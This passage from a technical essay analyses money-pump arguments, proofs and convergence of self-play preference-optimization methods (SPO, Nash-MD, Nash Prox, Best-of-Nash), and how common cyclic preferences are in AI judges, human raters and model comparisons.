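| Fine-grained | It prefers "A and keeping the plan" to "C and breaking the plan". | A past plan gives no reason to care about following it now. |
| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to depart. | It does prefer C, so this offers no protection. |

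The natural defense of the counter-preferential version is that the plan serves the agent's interests. Without it, the agent would end up with A⁻, which is worse than keeping A for free. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but not to follow it at the last offer. By then A⁻ is no longer an option, and the agent is choosing between A and C, of which it prefers C.

Gustafsson also objects that the revision and constraint versions give the agent an extra option, the power to change its preferences or bind itself, which the original problem doesn't include. If we add this option, the exploiter can attach a high enough cost to it that using it isn't worthwhile.

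The objection to the fine-grained version is that it is irrational to care about some things, such as having kept a plan, for their own sake. This objection is more open to dispute, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it goes beyond a purely formal theory of rational choice. Someone who thinks we should assess plans as wholes will reject both the objection and the principle that only the options still within reach matter. Gustafsson and McClennen therefore disagree largely about whether rationality applies to each moment or to the whole plan.

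The constraint version is less strange for software than for people. A developer can build a system that draws one response and ignores later offers before any exploiter appears. Gustafsson could still call the preferences irrational, but nobody could make money from them in this way.

### Training on whole trajectories

Training can have a similar effect without an explicit rule against trading. Suppose the judge compares whole trajectories, meaning complete records of what an agent did and what it ended up with. The developer then looks for the maximal lottery over trajectories. Let K be a trajectory in which the agent keeps its money, and L one that ends with the same response but less money. The following result holds for any finite set of trajectories:

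If K does at least as well as L against every other trajectory, and K beats L head to head, then L has probability zero in every maximal lottery.

To prove it, let p be a maximal lottery and suppose that p(L) is positive. Let s be the frozen score, the win probability against p. Then

s(K) − s(L) = sum over z of p(z) · [P(K ≻ z) − P(L ≻ z)].

No term in this sum is negative. When z is neither K nor L, this holds by assumption. When z is K or L, the bracket equals P(K ≻ L) − 1/2, which is positive. Since p(L) is also positive, the term for L is positive, so s(K) > s(L). But L is in the support, so s(L) is already 1/2, the highest possible frozen score. This contradiction means p(L) must be zero.

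Dutta and Laslier (1999), in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, say that K "covers" L when this condition holds. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) notes that covering is transitive even when the underlying preferences are not. Covering therefore can't form a cycle, so some trajectory is always uncovered.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the possible results are A, A⁻, B and C. A beats A⁻ 52% of the time and does 2 percentage points better than A⁻ against both B and C, so A covers A⁻. An agent that follows the maximal lottery therefore never pays the fee. The lottery still gives A, B and C their usual weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, because none of them covers another. For example, B loses to A 80% of the time but does better than A against C.

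A policy can produce this lottery by always refusing to pay, accepting B a sixth of the time, and accepting C 60% of the time if the exploiter gets that far. At the last offer, it keeps A 40% of the time, although the judge prefers C to A. B is no longer available at that point, but the policy's choice still depends on it. The policy therefore behaves like a resolute agent and breaks Gustafsson's rule that only the options still within reach matter. It also acts against its own preference if the model itself prefers C to A at that moment, but we can't determine that from the judge's comparisons.

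Assessing the whole series at once is essential. Gustafsson considers a similar rule for agents with cyclic preferences, under which an agent never chooses an option if another available option beats it and everything it beats. In a choice among A, A⁻, B and C, this rules out A⁻. But an agent that applies the rule separately at each step of the basic pump can still lose money. By the time it can swap B for A⁻, the free A is no longer available, so the rule allows the swap.

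### What the proof requires

The proof applies only if the judge penalizes the lost money when comparing K and L directly. A judge that sees only the final response can't tell K from L, so it treats them as tied. Penalizing the loss in some other comparison isn't enough. Suppose K and L tie head to head, while a third trajectory always loses to K and always beats L. An even mixture of K and L wins half the time against each of the three, so it is a maximal lottery even though it includes L. Dutta and Laslier note more generally that equilibrium mixtures can include options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

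The judge must also count the loss in every comparison, including those that K loses. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) considers a condition that looks only at the opponents an option defeats. This would be too weak here, as an example with two more trajectories, M and N, shows:

- K beats L 55% of the time.
- K and L each beat M 70% of the time.
- M beats N 75% of the time.
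- N beats K 90% of the time but beats L only 55% of the time.

K beats L and does as well as L against M, the only trajectory that L defeats. Yet the maximal lottery gives L 50%, M 10%, N 40% and K 0%, because K does so badly against N. One strange comparison by the judge can therefore lead to a policy that loses money half the time.

If the judge makes only small errors, the result weakens gradually. Suppose K beats L with probability 1/2 + δ, and against any other trajectory K does worse than L by at most ε. If L has positive probability, the same sum shows that

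p(K) + p(L) ≤ ε / (ε + δ).

With an ε of one percentage point, a judge that always prefers K to L limits this total to about 2%, while one that prefers K only 52% of the time allows up to a third. It therefore helps if the judge is decisive when two trajectories differ only in the money lost.

Agreement among human raters can provide the necessary condition. Brandl and colleagues credit Fishburn with observing that a maximal lottery never includes an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. When each rater has a transitive ranking, this follows from the proof above, since anyone who ranks L above a third trajectory also ranks K above it. A unanimous preference isn't enough with a cyclic judge, because if the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the maximal lottery still gives each option a probability of one third.

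The penalty for moving away from a reference policy also matters, because it keeps the policy from ruling out any trajectory that the reference allows. In the running example, A's frozen score is 0.02 higher than A⁻'s. With a uniform reference over trajectories and a penalty strength of 0.1, the policy chooses A⁻ about 82% as often as A, since exp(−0.02/0.1) ≈ 0.82. At a penalty strength of 0.01, the figure is about 14%. Training with a strong penalty would therefore do little to discourage small losses, even with a perfect judge.

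The proof also doesn't establish how a model will handle trades that weren't in its training. A model might learn to avoid paying for what it already has, or it might learn only to refuse a particular series of offers. If it treats the last offer as a new choice between A and C, regardless of earlier trades, it will take C every time.

The whole circle of trades must also fall within one trajectory. Suppose each episode contains one trade, the agent carries what it holds into the next episode, and the judge assesses each episode separately. None of the trades (A for C⁻, C for B⁻, or B for A⁻) returns the agent to what it held at the start of that episode. No episode contains a loss that the judge can compare with keeping A for free, so the agent can go around the cycle indefinitely.

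In single-turn training, the judge compares two responses to one prompt. The model never trades one response for another or pays a fee, so even with a cyclic judge it loses nothing to a money pump during training, and training gives it no reason to avoid one. If a developer later uses the model as an agent that buys and sells, its behavior will depend on what it learned elsewhere about keeping track of its losses.

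## What do the training algorithms leave in the finished model?

The finished model can be a mixed policy, a nearly deterministic one, or a best response to a fixed opponent, depending on the algorithm and on how the developer ends training. Plain self-play is guaranteed to produce the maximal lottery only as an average over the whole training run. When the judge's preferences are cyclic, each saved copy of the model may favor a single response. For newer methods, there are proofs that the last copy approaches the regularized equilibrium, but the versions used on language models differ from the ones the proofs cover. Most experiments measure win rates or averages over training, which provide little evidence of how one finished model chooses.

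### A reward that moves

Self-play preference optimization (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues introduced, turns the game into ordinary reinforcement learning with a changing reward. The model produces several responses, the judge compares them, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In the idealized version, the reward of response y at step t is its win probability against the current policy π_t:

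s_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t).

The policy then shifts toward the responses with high rewards:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · s_t(y)),

where η is the step size. The game has two players, but training needs only one model. If two identical copies update by the same rule, they get the same rewards, because the game treats both players alike, and so they stay identical. Training one model takes less memory and avoids the instability of training two models against each other.

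At every step, the model climbs a scalar, as in RLHF. But the scalar changes with the policy, as the running example shows:

| Current policy | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

A policy that mostly answers A moves toward C. Once it mostly answers C, it moves toward B, and then back toward A. If the policy ever stops moving, this reward becomes the frozen score.

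### The average and the last checkpoint

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies in a run approaches the maximal lottery. They assume a training rule with no regret. This means that, over a long run, the model earns nearly as much reward per step as the best fixed response would have earned against the same opponents. The update above has this property if the step size suits the length of the run. The argument has three steps:

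1. Every policy wins half the time against itself, so the model's average reward is exactly 1/2.
2. Because the rule has no regret, no fixed response can have averaged much more than 1/2 against the same series of policies.
3. A response's average win probability against a series of policies equals its win probability against their average. So no response beats the average policy much more than half the time.

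For three responses to a single prompt, the bound implies that after 10,000 updates the average policy wins at least 47.9% of the time against any other policy.

To use the average policy, a developer would have to save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every update and pick one at random for each response. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single checkpoint, and in the running example the checkpoints actually move away from the lottery. Let p be the maximal lottery, and measure the distance from it by the KL divergence. The update formula gives

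KL(p, π_{t+1}) − KL(p, π_t) = ln[sum over y of π_t(y) · exp(η · s_t(y))] − η · [sum over y of p(y) · s_t(y)].

The last sum is the lottery's win probability against π_t. In the running example, the lottery ties with every response, so this sum is always 1/2. The average reward under π_t is also 1/2, since π_t ties with itself. Because the exponential function is convex, the logarithm is at least η/2, and it is larger unless all the rewards are equal. The distance therefore grows with every update, unless the policy starts at the lottery.

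With small steps, the policy circles the lottery in a slowly widening spiral. Close to the lottery, each update moves the policy sideways by about 0.1η times its current distance from the lottery. At η = 1, one lap takes about 63 updates and increases that distance by 37%. At η = 0.1, a lap takes about 628 updates and increases it by 3%. The policy's average over many laps can still be close to the lottery.

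If the developer stops such a run after the spiral has grown wide, the finished model's most common response depends on when the run stopped. A model that mostly answered A at that point might look like an agent whose goal is to answer A, although a somewhat longer run would have produced one that mostly answered C. The apparent goal would describe the model's behavior, but the judge's preferences wouldn't explain why the model had that goal and not another.

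The practical version of SPO returns a single checkpoint. It compares each new response with a queue of recent ones, passes the win rates to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data. The validation step can reintroduce a fixed opponent. For example, the developer might measure each checkpoint's win rate against a starting model that gives A, B and C equally often. A has the highest win rate against that model, so the developer would tend to keep a checkpoint that mostly answers A, even though C beats A 60% of the time.

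The difference between the average and the last checkpoint matters much less when there is a clear Condorcet winner. Swamy and colleagues consider a case in which one response beats every other by at least some margin, and no other pair of responses has a larger margin. In this case, the probability of every other response falls exponentially during training, and the error of the average after T updates is roughly proportional to 1/T instead of 1/√T. The final checkpoint is nearly deterministic, as it would be under RLHF with a reward model that ranked the same response first.

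### Making the last checkpoint converge

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can stop the circling, because it pulls the policy inward at every update. In the running example, each update close to the equilibrium multiplies the deviation by about

√[(1 − ητ)² + (0.1η)²],

where τ is the penalty strength. This factor is below 1 only if η is less than 2τ/(τ² + 0.01). The step size must therefore stay below about 2 at τ = 0.01, and below about 0.2 at τ = 0.001. The weaker the penalty, the smaller the steps must be.

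Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD (for mirror descent) so that the last policy would converge. Each update has two parts. The algorithm first blends the current policy with the reference policy μ:

b_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

It then shifts this blend toward the responses that beat it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ b_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ b_t)).

Self-play with a penalty starts from the same blend as Nash-MD, but it rewards responses for beating the current policy, while Nash-MD rewards them for beating the blend. Both algorithms need to keep only the current and reference policies, not a collection of old checkpoints.

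Let π* be the regularized equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The first term is the inward pull, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. The step size must shrink to remove this error, but if it shrinks too fast, the inward pull fades before the policy arrives. They set η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, which gives

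KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

We can check this by induction. If the bound holds at step t, the two terms at the next step add up to 8/τ² times [t/((t + 1)(t + 2)) + 1/(t + 2)²], which is less than 8/(τ²(t + 2)). The starting policy doesn't matter, because at the first step ητ = 1 and the blend is the reference policy.

The bound is very loose in the running example. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the policy answers A 57.6% of the time and B and C 21.2% each after the first update. After three updates, it answers A 55.3% of the time, B 16.8% and C 27.9%, compared with 43.7%, 19.6% and 36.6% at equilibrium. The KL divergence is then about 0.03, while the bound is 200. The bound also loosens quickly as the penalty weakens. At τ = 0.01, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes 8 million updates.

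*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* later proved that the last policy also converges under self-play with a penalty. But unlike the Nash-MD bound, its bound on the speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response, which is tiny for a language model.

The version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues ran on a language model differs from the one in their proof. It takes a single gradient step where the proof requires a full optimization. It forms the opponent by blending the current and reference policies one token at a time, rather than blending their probabilities for whole responses. It also sets the reference policy's share of that blend separately from the penalty. With a share of zero, the method is plain self-play, which they don't expect to converge, and with a share of one, it trains a best response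 to the fixed starting model. Shares between 12.5% and 37.5% gave the best results in their summarization experiment, but they measured only win rates, so we don't know how mixed the resulting policies were.

Another variant trains the model against an opponent whose parameters are a running average of the model's past parameters. This requires few computing resources, but the guarantee for the average policy doesn't apply. A neural network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters isn't equivalent to mixing the policies.

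### Adding a second anchor

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) studies self-play when the policy has parameters, as a neural network does, and training uses noisy gradients. It proves that the last policy converges if the penalty is strong enough, but leaves open whether this condition is necessary or just a limitation of the proof.

Their method avoids the condition by dividing training into stages. Each stage penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference and adds a second penalty for moving away from the policy at the end of the previous stage. The second penalty makes each stage's game easier to solve. It falls to zero once the policy stops changing between stages, so the method still reaches the original game's equilibrium. In their experiments, the second penalty was ten times as strong as the first. At that ratio, solving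 a stage exactly reduces the KL divergence from the equilibrium by about 5%, so a tenfold reduction takes about 47 stages. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the stages with an anchor policy that gradually follows the model.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on rock-paper-scissors, with a penalty strength of 0.01 and a reference policy that played the three moves 61%, 33% and 6% of the time. Nash Prox was more stable than plain self-play, but under every method the policy sometimes became easier to beat before it improved. They also trained a small network on random games with 100 actions, where the preferences among the actions changed from game to game. Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium on average over 25 runs.

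They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, an open language model, on about 80,000 prompts, with a smaller model as the judge. A larger model compared the responses in pairs. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the starting model, 56.3% against plain self-play, and 53.4% against online direct preference optimization (DPO), which assumes that preferences fit a reward model. These figures exclude the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the larger model's judgment changed when the order of the two responses was reversed.

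Online DPO, which assumes a scalar reward, diverged in the random games, but on the language model it beat plain self-play 52.8% of the time. It was therefore competitive with methods that don't make that assumption. Cycles may have mattered little for these prompts, or differences in how well each method optimized its objective may have outweighed any effect of the cycles.

The way Tiapkin and colleagues chose their settings further complicates the result. For each method, they selected the learning rate and penalty that gave the highest win rate against the starting model. So although the training objective was an equilibrium, they chose among the finished models by how well each did against one fixed opponent.

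### Three tests with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a choice among three options, with a population of three groups. Each group preferred one option to another and was otherwise indifferent, and together their preferences formed a cycle. Changing the group sizes changed the maximal lottery, so the test could distinguish the lottery from a policy that chose uniformly at random. They trained a small network for 50 million steps. SPO matched the lottery almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while a policy trained on a reward model nearly always chose the same option.

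This was a demanding baseline because its reward model was refitted during training, once every 16 policy updates. Refitting often enough on the policy's own choices could in theory make a reward model behave like SPO's moving reward, but refitting more often made training unstable, and refitting less often made the policy settle on an arbitrary option sooner.

But the SPO result is an average over all 50 million steps. It confirms the theorem but doesn't show that any single checkpoint mixed the options in the right proportions. A policy that spent a third of the run on each option would have the same average as one that always mixed them equally. The reward-model result is easier to interpret, because the average can only be close to one option if the policy chose that option for most of the run.

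The other cyclic test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on flat ground. The judge compared where two walks ended. Direction counted for 70% of the score, and a walk lost this part to any walk that ended within the next 45 degrees around the circle. Distance from the center, up to a radius of 10, counted for the other 30%. No direction is best under this rule, so by symmetry the lottery should spread the walks evenly around the circle.

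During training, the robot's final position swept around full circles with a radius of about 10. Swamy and colleagues plotted the position once every 100,000 steps and saw the same pattern in all ten runs. The steady sweep suggests that each checkpoint mostly walked in one direction, and that this direction kept changing as the model learned to beat its recent self. If each checkpoint had chosen a direction at random, successive points would have jumped around the circle. Swamy and colleagues also rewarded the policy for staying random, so each checkpoint's behavior probably varied somewhat, but the plots don't show by how much.

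Ant is therefore the clearest sign that self-play can leave a cycle in the training history but not in the finished model. But it isn't an exact test of the theorem, which requires the two scores in a comparison to add up to one. In the published scoring code, two walks that both end beyond the radius of 10 each get full marks for distance, so their scores don't meet that requirement.

The self-play method in the color experiments was also SPO. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say the policy trained on the cyclic voters converged to an even mixture of the three colors, which suggests that the later checkpoints were themselves mixed. But their published algorithm returns a mixture of all the checkpoints, so some of the mixing could have come from differences between checkpoints.

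The setup also favored an even split. It replaced 10% of each training batch with randomly drawn colors so that no color could disappear, increased the reward for randomness, and used no penalty for moving away from the original model. Since the three voters had nearly equal weight, the correct lottery was also nearly even, and a model with no preference among the colors would have given the same answers. Unequal weights, like those in the three-option test, would have distinguished a model that had learned the correct lottery from one with no preference.

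### Solving the game after training

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model's parameters alone and solve the game each time a user sends a prompt. Their method, Best-of-Nash, has four steps:

1. The model generates N responses to the prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair. With 64 responses, this takes 2,016 comparisons.
3. A standard optimization program finds the maximal lottery over these responses.
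4. The system draws its answer from that lottery.

Here training leaves no trace of the judge in the model. Any cycle stays in the judge, which the system uses for every prompt. The model generates a menu of responses, and the system solves a new game for each menu. If the menu contains only two of the responses A, B and C, the system returns the one the judge prefers. Its choices between pairs therefore reproduce the judge's cycle exactly, and no model has to generalize from one menu to another.

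The number of samples therefore affects how often the system gives each response. Suppose the model generates A, B and C equally often. With two samples, the system gives each response a third of the time. With three samples, it gives A 33.3% of the time, B 29.6% and C 37.0%. With 64 samples, all three responses almost certainly appear, and the system chooses among them with the full lottery's probabilities of 33.3%, 16.7% and 50%.

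A second version of the method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the optimization program with repeated self-play updates over the N responses and returns the average of the resulting policies. Averaging is easy here because each policy is a list of N probabilities, whereas for a fine-tuned model it would mean storing many copies of the network.

Hosseini and colleagues tested both versions on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with 64 samples per prompt. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset, and ties counted as half a win.

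| Dataset | Original model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

The last column shows a simpler rule that picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other samples. It did almost as well because this response was also the Condorcet winner in 73.8% of the sampled sets, so the two rules agreed. Solving the game therefore gave a single answer in most cases, although the method allows mixtures.

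In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with Nash-MD on one pass through the HelpSteer2 data. This raised its win rate against the reference answers from 34.2% to 41.5%. Best-of-Nash, which used the same judge to select from 64 responses by the original model, reached 50.5%. The fine-tuned model generated only one response per prompt, so the gap reflects Best-of-Nash's extra computation as well as any failure of the training to reach the equilibrium.

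The guarantee for Best-of-Nash isn't much use for long responses. It puts the result within 3εC of an equilibrium, where ε is the judge's typical error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response. If that probability is one in a million, C is a million. With an ε of 0.1, the guarantee would then require about 12 million samples and allow a distance of up to 300,000, although the distance can never exceed 1. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, so the good experimental results must come from features of real responses and judges that the theorem doesn't use.

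### What a developer would end up with

The methods would produce quite different policies in the running example, even if each one worked perfectly. The table uses a uniform starting policy.

| Method | A | B | C | Win probability in worst matchup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the starting policy, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% (against C) |
| Self-play, no penalty, random checkpoint for each answer | about 33% | about 17% | about 50% | about 50% |
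| Self-play, no penalty, final checkpoint | varies | varies | varies | varies |
| Nash-MD or the proximal method, τ = 0.01 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 49.7% (against C) |
| The same model at temperature 0.5 | 32.0% | 6.7% | 61.3% | 47.3% (against B) |
| Best-of-Nash with 64 samples | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Developers use the temperature setting to make a model's output more or less random. If each response is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. This favors the most common response and makes the policy easier to beat. A model that has reached the equilibrium therefore stays there only if the developer samples from it the same way as in training.

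None of these experiments tested one finished model's choices across different menus. The three-option test always offered the same three options. Tiapkin and colleagues changed the preferences in their random games but kept the same 100 actions. The color experiments used a separate policy for each menu. Best-of-Nash has a new menu with every prompt, but Hosseini and colleagues didn't remove responses from a sampled set to see how the choice changed. So where a model's final policy is mixed, we don't know whether it would reproduce the judge's cycle on pairs of responses or keep the fixed proportions it learned.

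It is also unclear how widely these methods are used outside research. Researchers at Google DeepMind helped develop Nash-MD and the proximal method and ran the color experiments, but they used small models, and their publications don't establish whether the company trains its released models this way. Computing time may be one obstacle. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing software, mainly because sampling from the blended policy is slow.

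## How often are the preferences used in training cyclic?

Cycles seem uncommon among responses that clearly differ in quality and more common among near-ties. Studies of AI judges report cycles in about 1% to 15% of the triples tested. A cycle matters for the policy only if it is at the top, leaving no Condorcet winner, because otherwise the policy is an ordinary maximizer. Few researchers have measured this directly, but in the experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, at least 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses had a Condorcet winner. A theorem implies that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, but it assumes a small panel of raters.

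### Small panels and many responses

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) works out when cycles and Condorcet winners occur, assuming that each rater strictly ranks the responses. When no majority vote is tied, scores can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. If there is no Condorcet winner, the NLHF policy with no penalty mixes at least three responses.

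A cycle outside the Smith set (the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it) does not affect this policy. Even within the Smith set, the policy may leave some responses out. In one example, four responses form a cycle, but the policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

A rater can rank three responses in six ways. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that if every division of the population among these rankings is equally likely, majority preferences are cyclic about 6% of the time.

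For larger numbers of responses, they apply Luce's rule repeatedly. Each response has a fixed weight λ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Suppose that at least three raters do this independently and that all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds. For n responses,

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

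where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

A simple case shows why the probability of a cycle rises so quickly with the number of responses. With three raters and equal weights, there are 216 combinations of rankings for any three responses, and 12 of them produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). With 63 responses this is 30%, so the chance of a cycle is at least 70%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%.

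The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is proportional to 1/√n with three raters, n^(−2/3) with five, and 1/n with any even number of raters. It still tends to zero if a minority of the raters have arbitrary rankings.

These results are for a fixed number of raters and a growing number of responses. Adding raters has the opposite effect when the weights differ. Suppose the best response has a weight of 2 and its 63 rivals each have a weight of 1, so each rater prefers the best response to any given rival with probability 2/3. With three raters, each rival wins the majority vote against the best response 26% of the time, so on average 16 rivals beat it. With 101 raters, the best response beats all 63 rivals more than 95% of the time.

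The difference matters because a judge estimates what a randomly drawn rater prefers, rather than how three particular raters would vote. In this model, a random rater prefers y to z with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(z)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards equal to ln λ, so a perfect judge of the whole population would have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise by chance in small panels, and they would affect training if a judge learned from a few raters and reproduced their chance majorities. Cycles persist in a large population only if groups of raters disagree in a structured way, as Brandt's five voters do.

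### Cycles in AI judges

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) defines the usual measure, which is the fraction of triples that are cyclic. A judge that chose at random would score 25%, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a complete count of cyclic triples for Jev, the commercial model that Rajput and colleagues also tested. Jev compared 80 responses in every possible pair, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were cyclic.

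*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates for models judging long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with Jev's because the LFQA-HP-1M test skips triples in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons. Such triples can't be cyclic, so skipping them raises the rate. *ELSPR* (2025) reports significant non-transitivity even in GPT-4, and notes that the six prompt templates Yi Xu and colleagues tried in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) helped only a little.

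Some of these cycles come from the order in which the judge reads the responses. A judge that has no preference among A, B and C might always pick the response listed second. If a researcher asks it to compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, in those orders, it picks B, C and A, which is a cycle. If the last comparison lists A before C, the judge picks C and the cycle disappears.

*JEV versus LLMs* tests for position bias by asking about each of 27,367 pairs in both orders. When Jev gave its choice a probability below 70%, swapping the order changed the winner in 28% of pairs. When the probability was above 85%, this almost never happened. About 98% of the reversals were in the less certain group, which contained fewer than a third of the pairs. Position bias is therefore a plausible cause of cycles among near-ties but a poor explanation for cycles among confident judgments.

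*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation for cycles. A model may have several transitive orderings and use different ones on different occasions, so its pooled answers can form a cycle even though each ordering is consistent. This affects how to interpret the judge but not how to find the equilibrium, which depends only on the pooled probabilities.

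A low share of cyclic triples doesn't guarantee a Condorcet winner. A single cycle among 82,160 triples rules one out if it involves the three best responses. Conversely, all 639 of Jev's cycles could be among responses that lose to a Condorcet winner.

A judge that chose at random would almost never produce a Condorcet winner among 64 responses, so the judge used by Hosseini and colleagues must have been largely consistent. They found no Condorcet winner in 26.2% of their sets, but the true figure may be lower because they checked only the response with the highest average win rate in each set.

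### Cycles in human judgments

Small panels of people produce some cycles by chance, so *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic designs, compares its cycle rates with the 21.1% expected from random rankings. Factions with conflicting rankings would raise the rate, while a weak shared ranking would lower it. The observed rate was at or below 21.1% on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. This suggests a shared ranking with individual noise, although small factions could have gone undetected with only 80 cases per criterion.

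How well scores predict people's choices is another clue to how common cycles are. Munos and colleagues trained a judge and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. At their best, the judge agreed with the raters in about 78% of test comparisons and the reward model in about 76%. If strong cycles were common in these data, the judge should have had a larger advantage. But the test set contained only high-confidence comparisons, which probably excluded many near-ties.

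These results concern groups. The main evidence here that individuals can have cyclic preferences comes from Butler and Pogrebna. In their lottery experiment, 26.5% of students' choice patterns were cyclic, excluding a control set. Students repeated all three choices in a set on 366 of 1,000 occasions, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles. The more consistent half of the students averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other half. If cycles were mostly errors, we would expect the more consistent students to produce fewer of them.

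Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that the usual tests of transitivity are unreliable. Pooling people's choices can create or hide a cycle. If a third of people have one cycle, a third the reverse cycle, and a third a transitive ranking, the pooled choices can look transitive. Unequal error rates also mislead. Someone who always picks A over B and B over C, but picks at random between A and C, will seem cyclic half the time.

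Birnbaum reanalyzed the data with a model that separates true preferences from errors. In the model, each person has one of the eight possible patterns of choice, and each of the three choices has its own error rate. Since true preferences should repeat more reliably than errors, Birnbaum could estimate both from the two rounds of choices.

In the reanalysis, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of real cycles in 3 of the 11 sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of people had cyclic preferences. In these cycles, people again rejected the lottery that was more likely to pay more. Across all 11 sets, an average of 18% of people had a cycle in this direction.

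The 51% estimate is less certain than it looks, because the model fit that set poorly. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same between rounds, so about as many students should switch to a pattern as away from it, but 33 students switched away from the main cycle and only 13 switched to it. The students had ranked all three lotteries between the two rounds, which may have changed their preferences.

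The assumption that every rater has a strict ranking is therefore too strong, but we can't infer from these lotteries how often it fails for text, because Butler and Pogrebna designed them to provoke cycles. Their control set, which resembled lotteries from earlier research, produced cycles only 6% of the time.

### Cycles among models

Researchers can also look for cycles by comparing whole models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* applies the maximal lottery to votes from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. On the pooled votes for 23 models, the lottery always selects Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there is no cycle at the top.

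The three-way cycle among Spanish speakers in the same paper is an invented example. In the actual votes, language groups sometimes disagree about which of two models is better. For the pair with the most disagreement, English-language voters preferred Opus 4, while Chinese-, Polish- and Russian-language voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because the pair is the most extreme of 253 possible pairs and the majorities rest on just 54, 5, 17 and 10 votes respectively.

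The paper proposes a robust lottery, which mixes Gemini 2.5 Pro with three other models to protect the group with the lowest win rate. The mixture hedges against differences between groups and is not evidence of a cycle.

In a smaller case, Munos and colleagues compared every pair of 14 text-summarization policies, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge and 2,000 samples per pair. A Nash-MD policy called MD1 beat all the others, so it was the Condorcet winner. Its narrowest win was 53.0% against MD3, another Nash-MD policy.

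The 14 policies form 364 triples, and two of these are cyclic:

- RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat EMA2* 51.2%, and EMA2* beat RLHF 51.0%. EMA2* is a policy whose parameters are a running average of earlier ones.
- RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat MD4 50.1%, and MD4, another Nash-MD policy, beat RLHF 50.1%.

Neither is good evidence of a real cycle. The 95% confidence intervals extend up to 2.3 percentage points on either side, so each of these results is consistent with a tie. Even if three policies were exactly tied, their measured win rates would form a cycle about a quarter of the time. Munos and colleagues would have needed about 9,600 samples per pair to distinguish a true win rate of 51% from a tie at 95% confidence.

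They also compared the policies using the training judge and including the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. MD1 again won every comparison, and this time none of the 364 triples was cyclic.

Both tables average over many prompts, so they are limited evidence about whether preferences between individual responses are cyclic. A cycle on one prompt can cancel the reverse cycle on another. Policies can also form a cycle when responses don't, as in the example with the numbers 1 to 9.

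### Conflicting criteria

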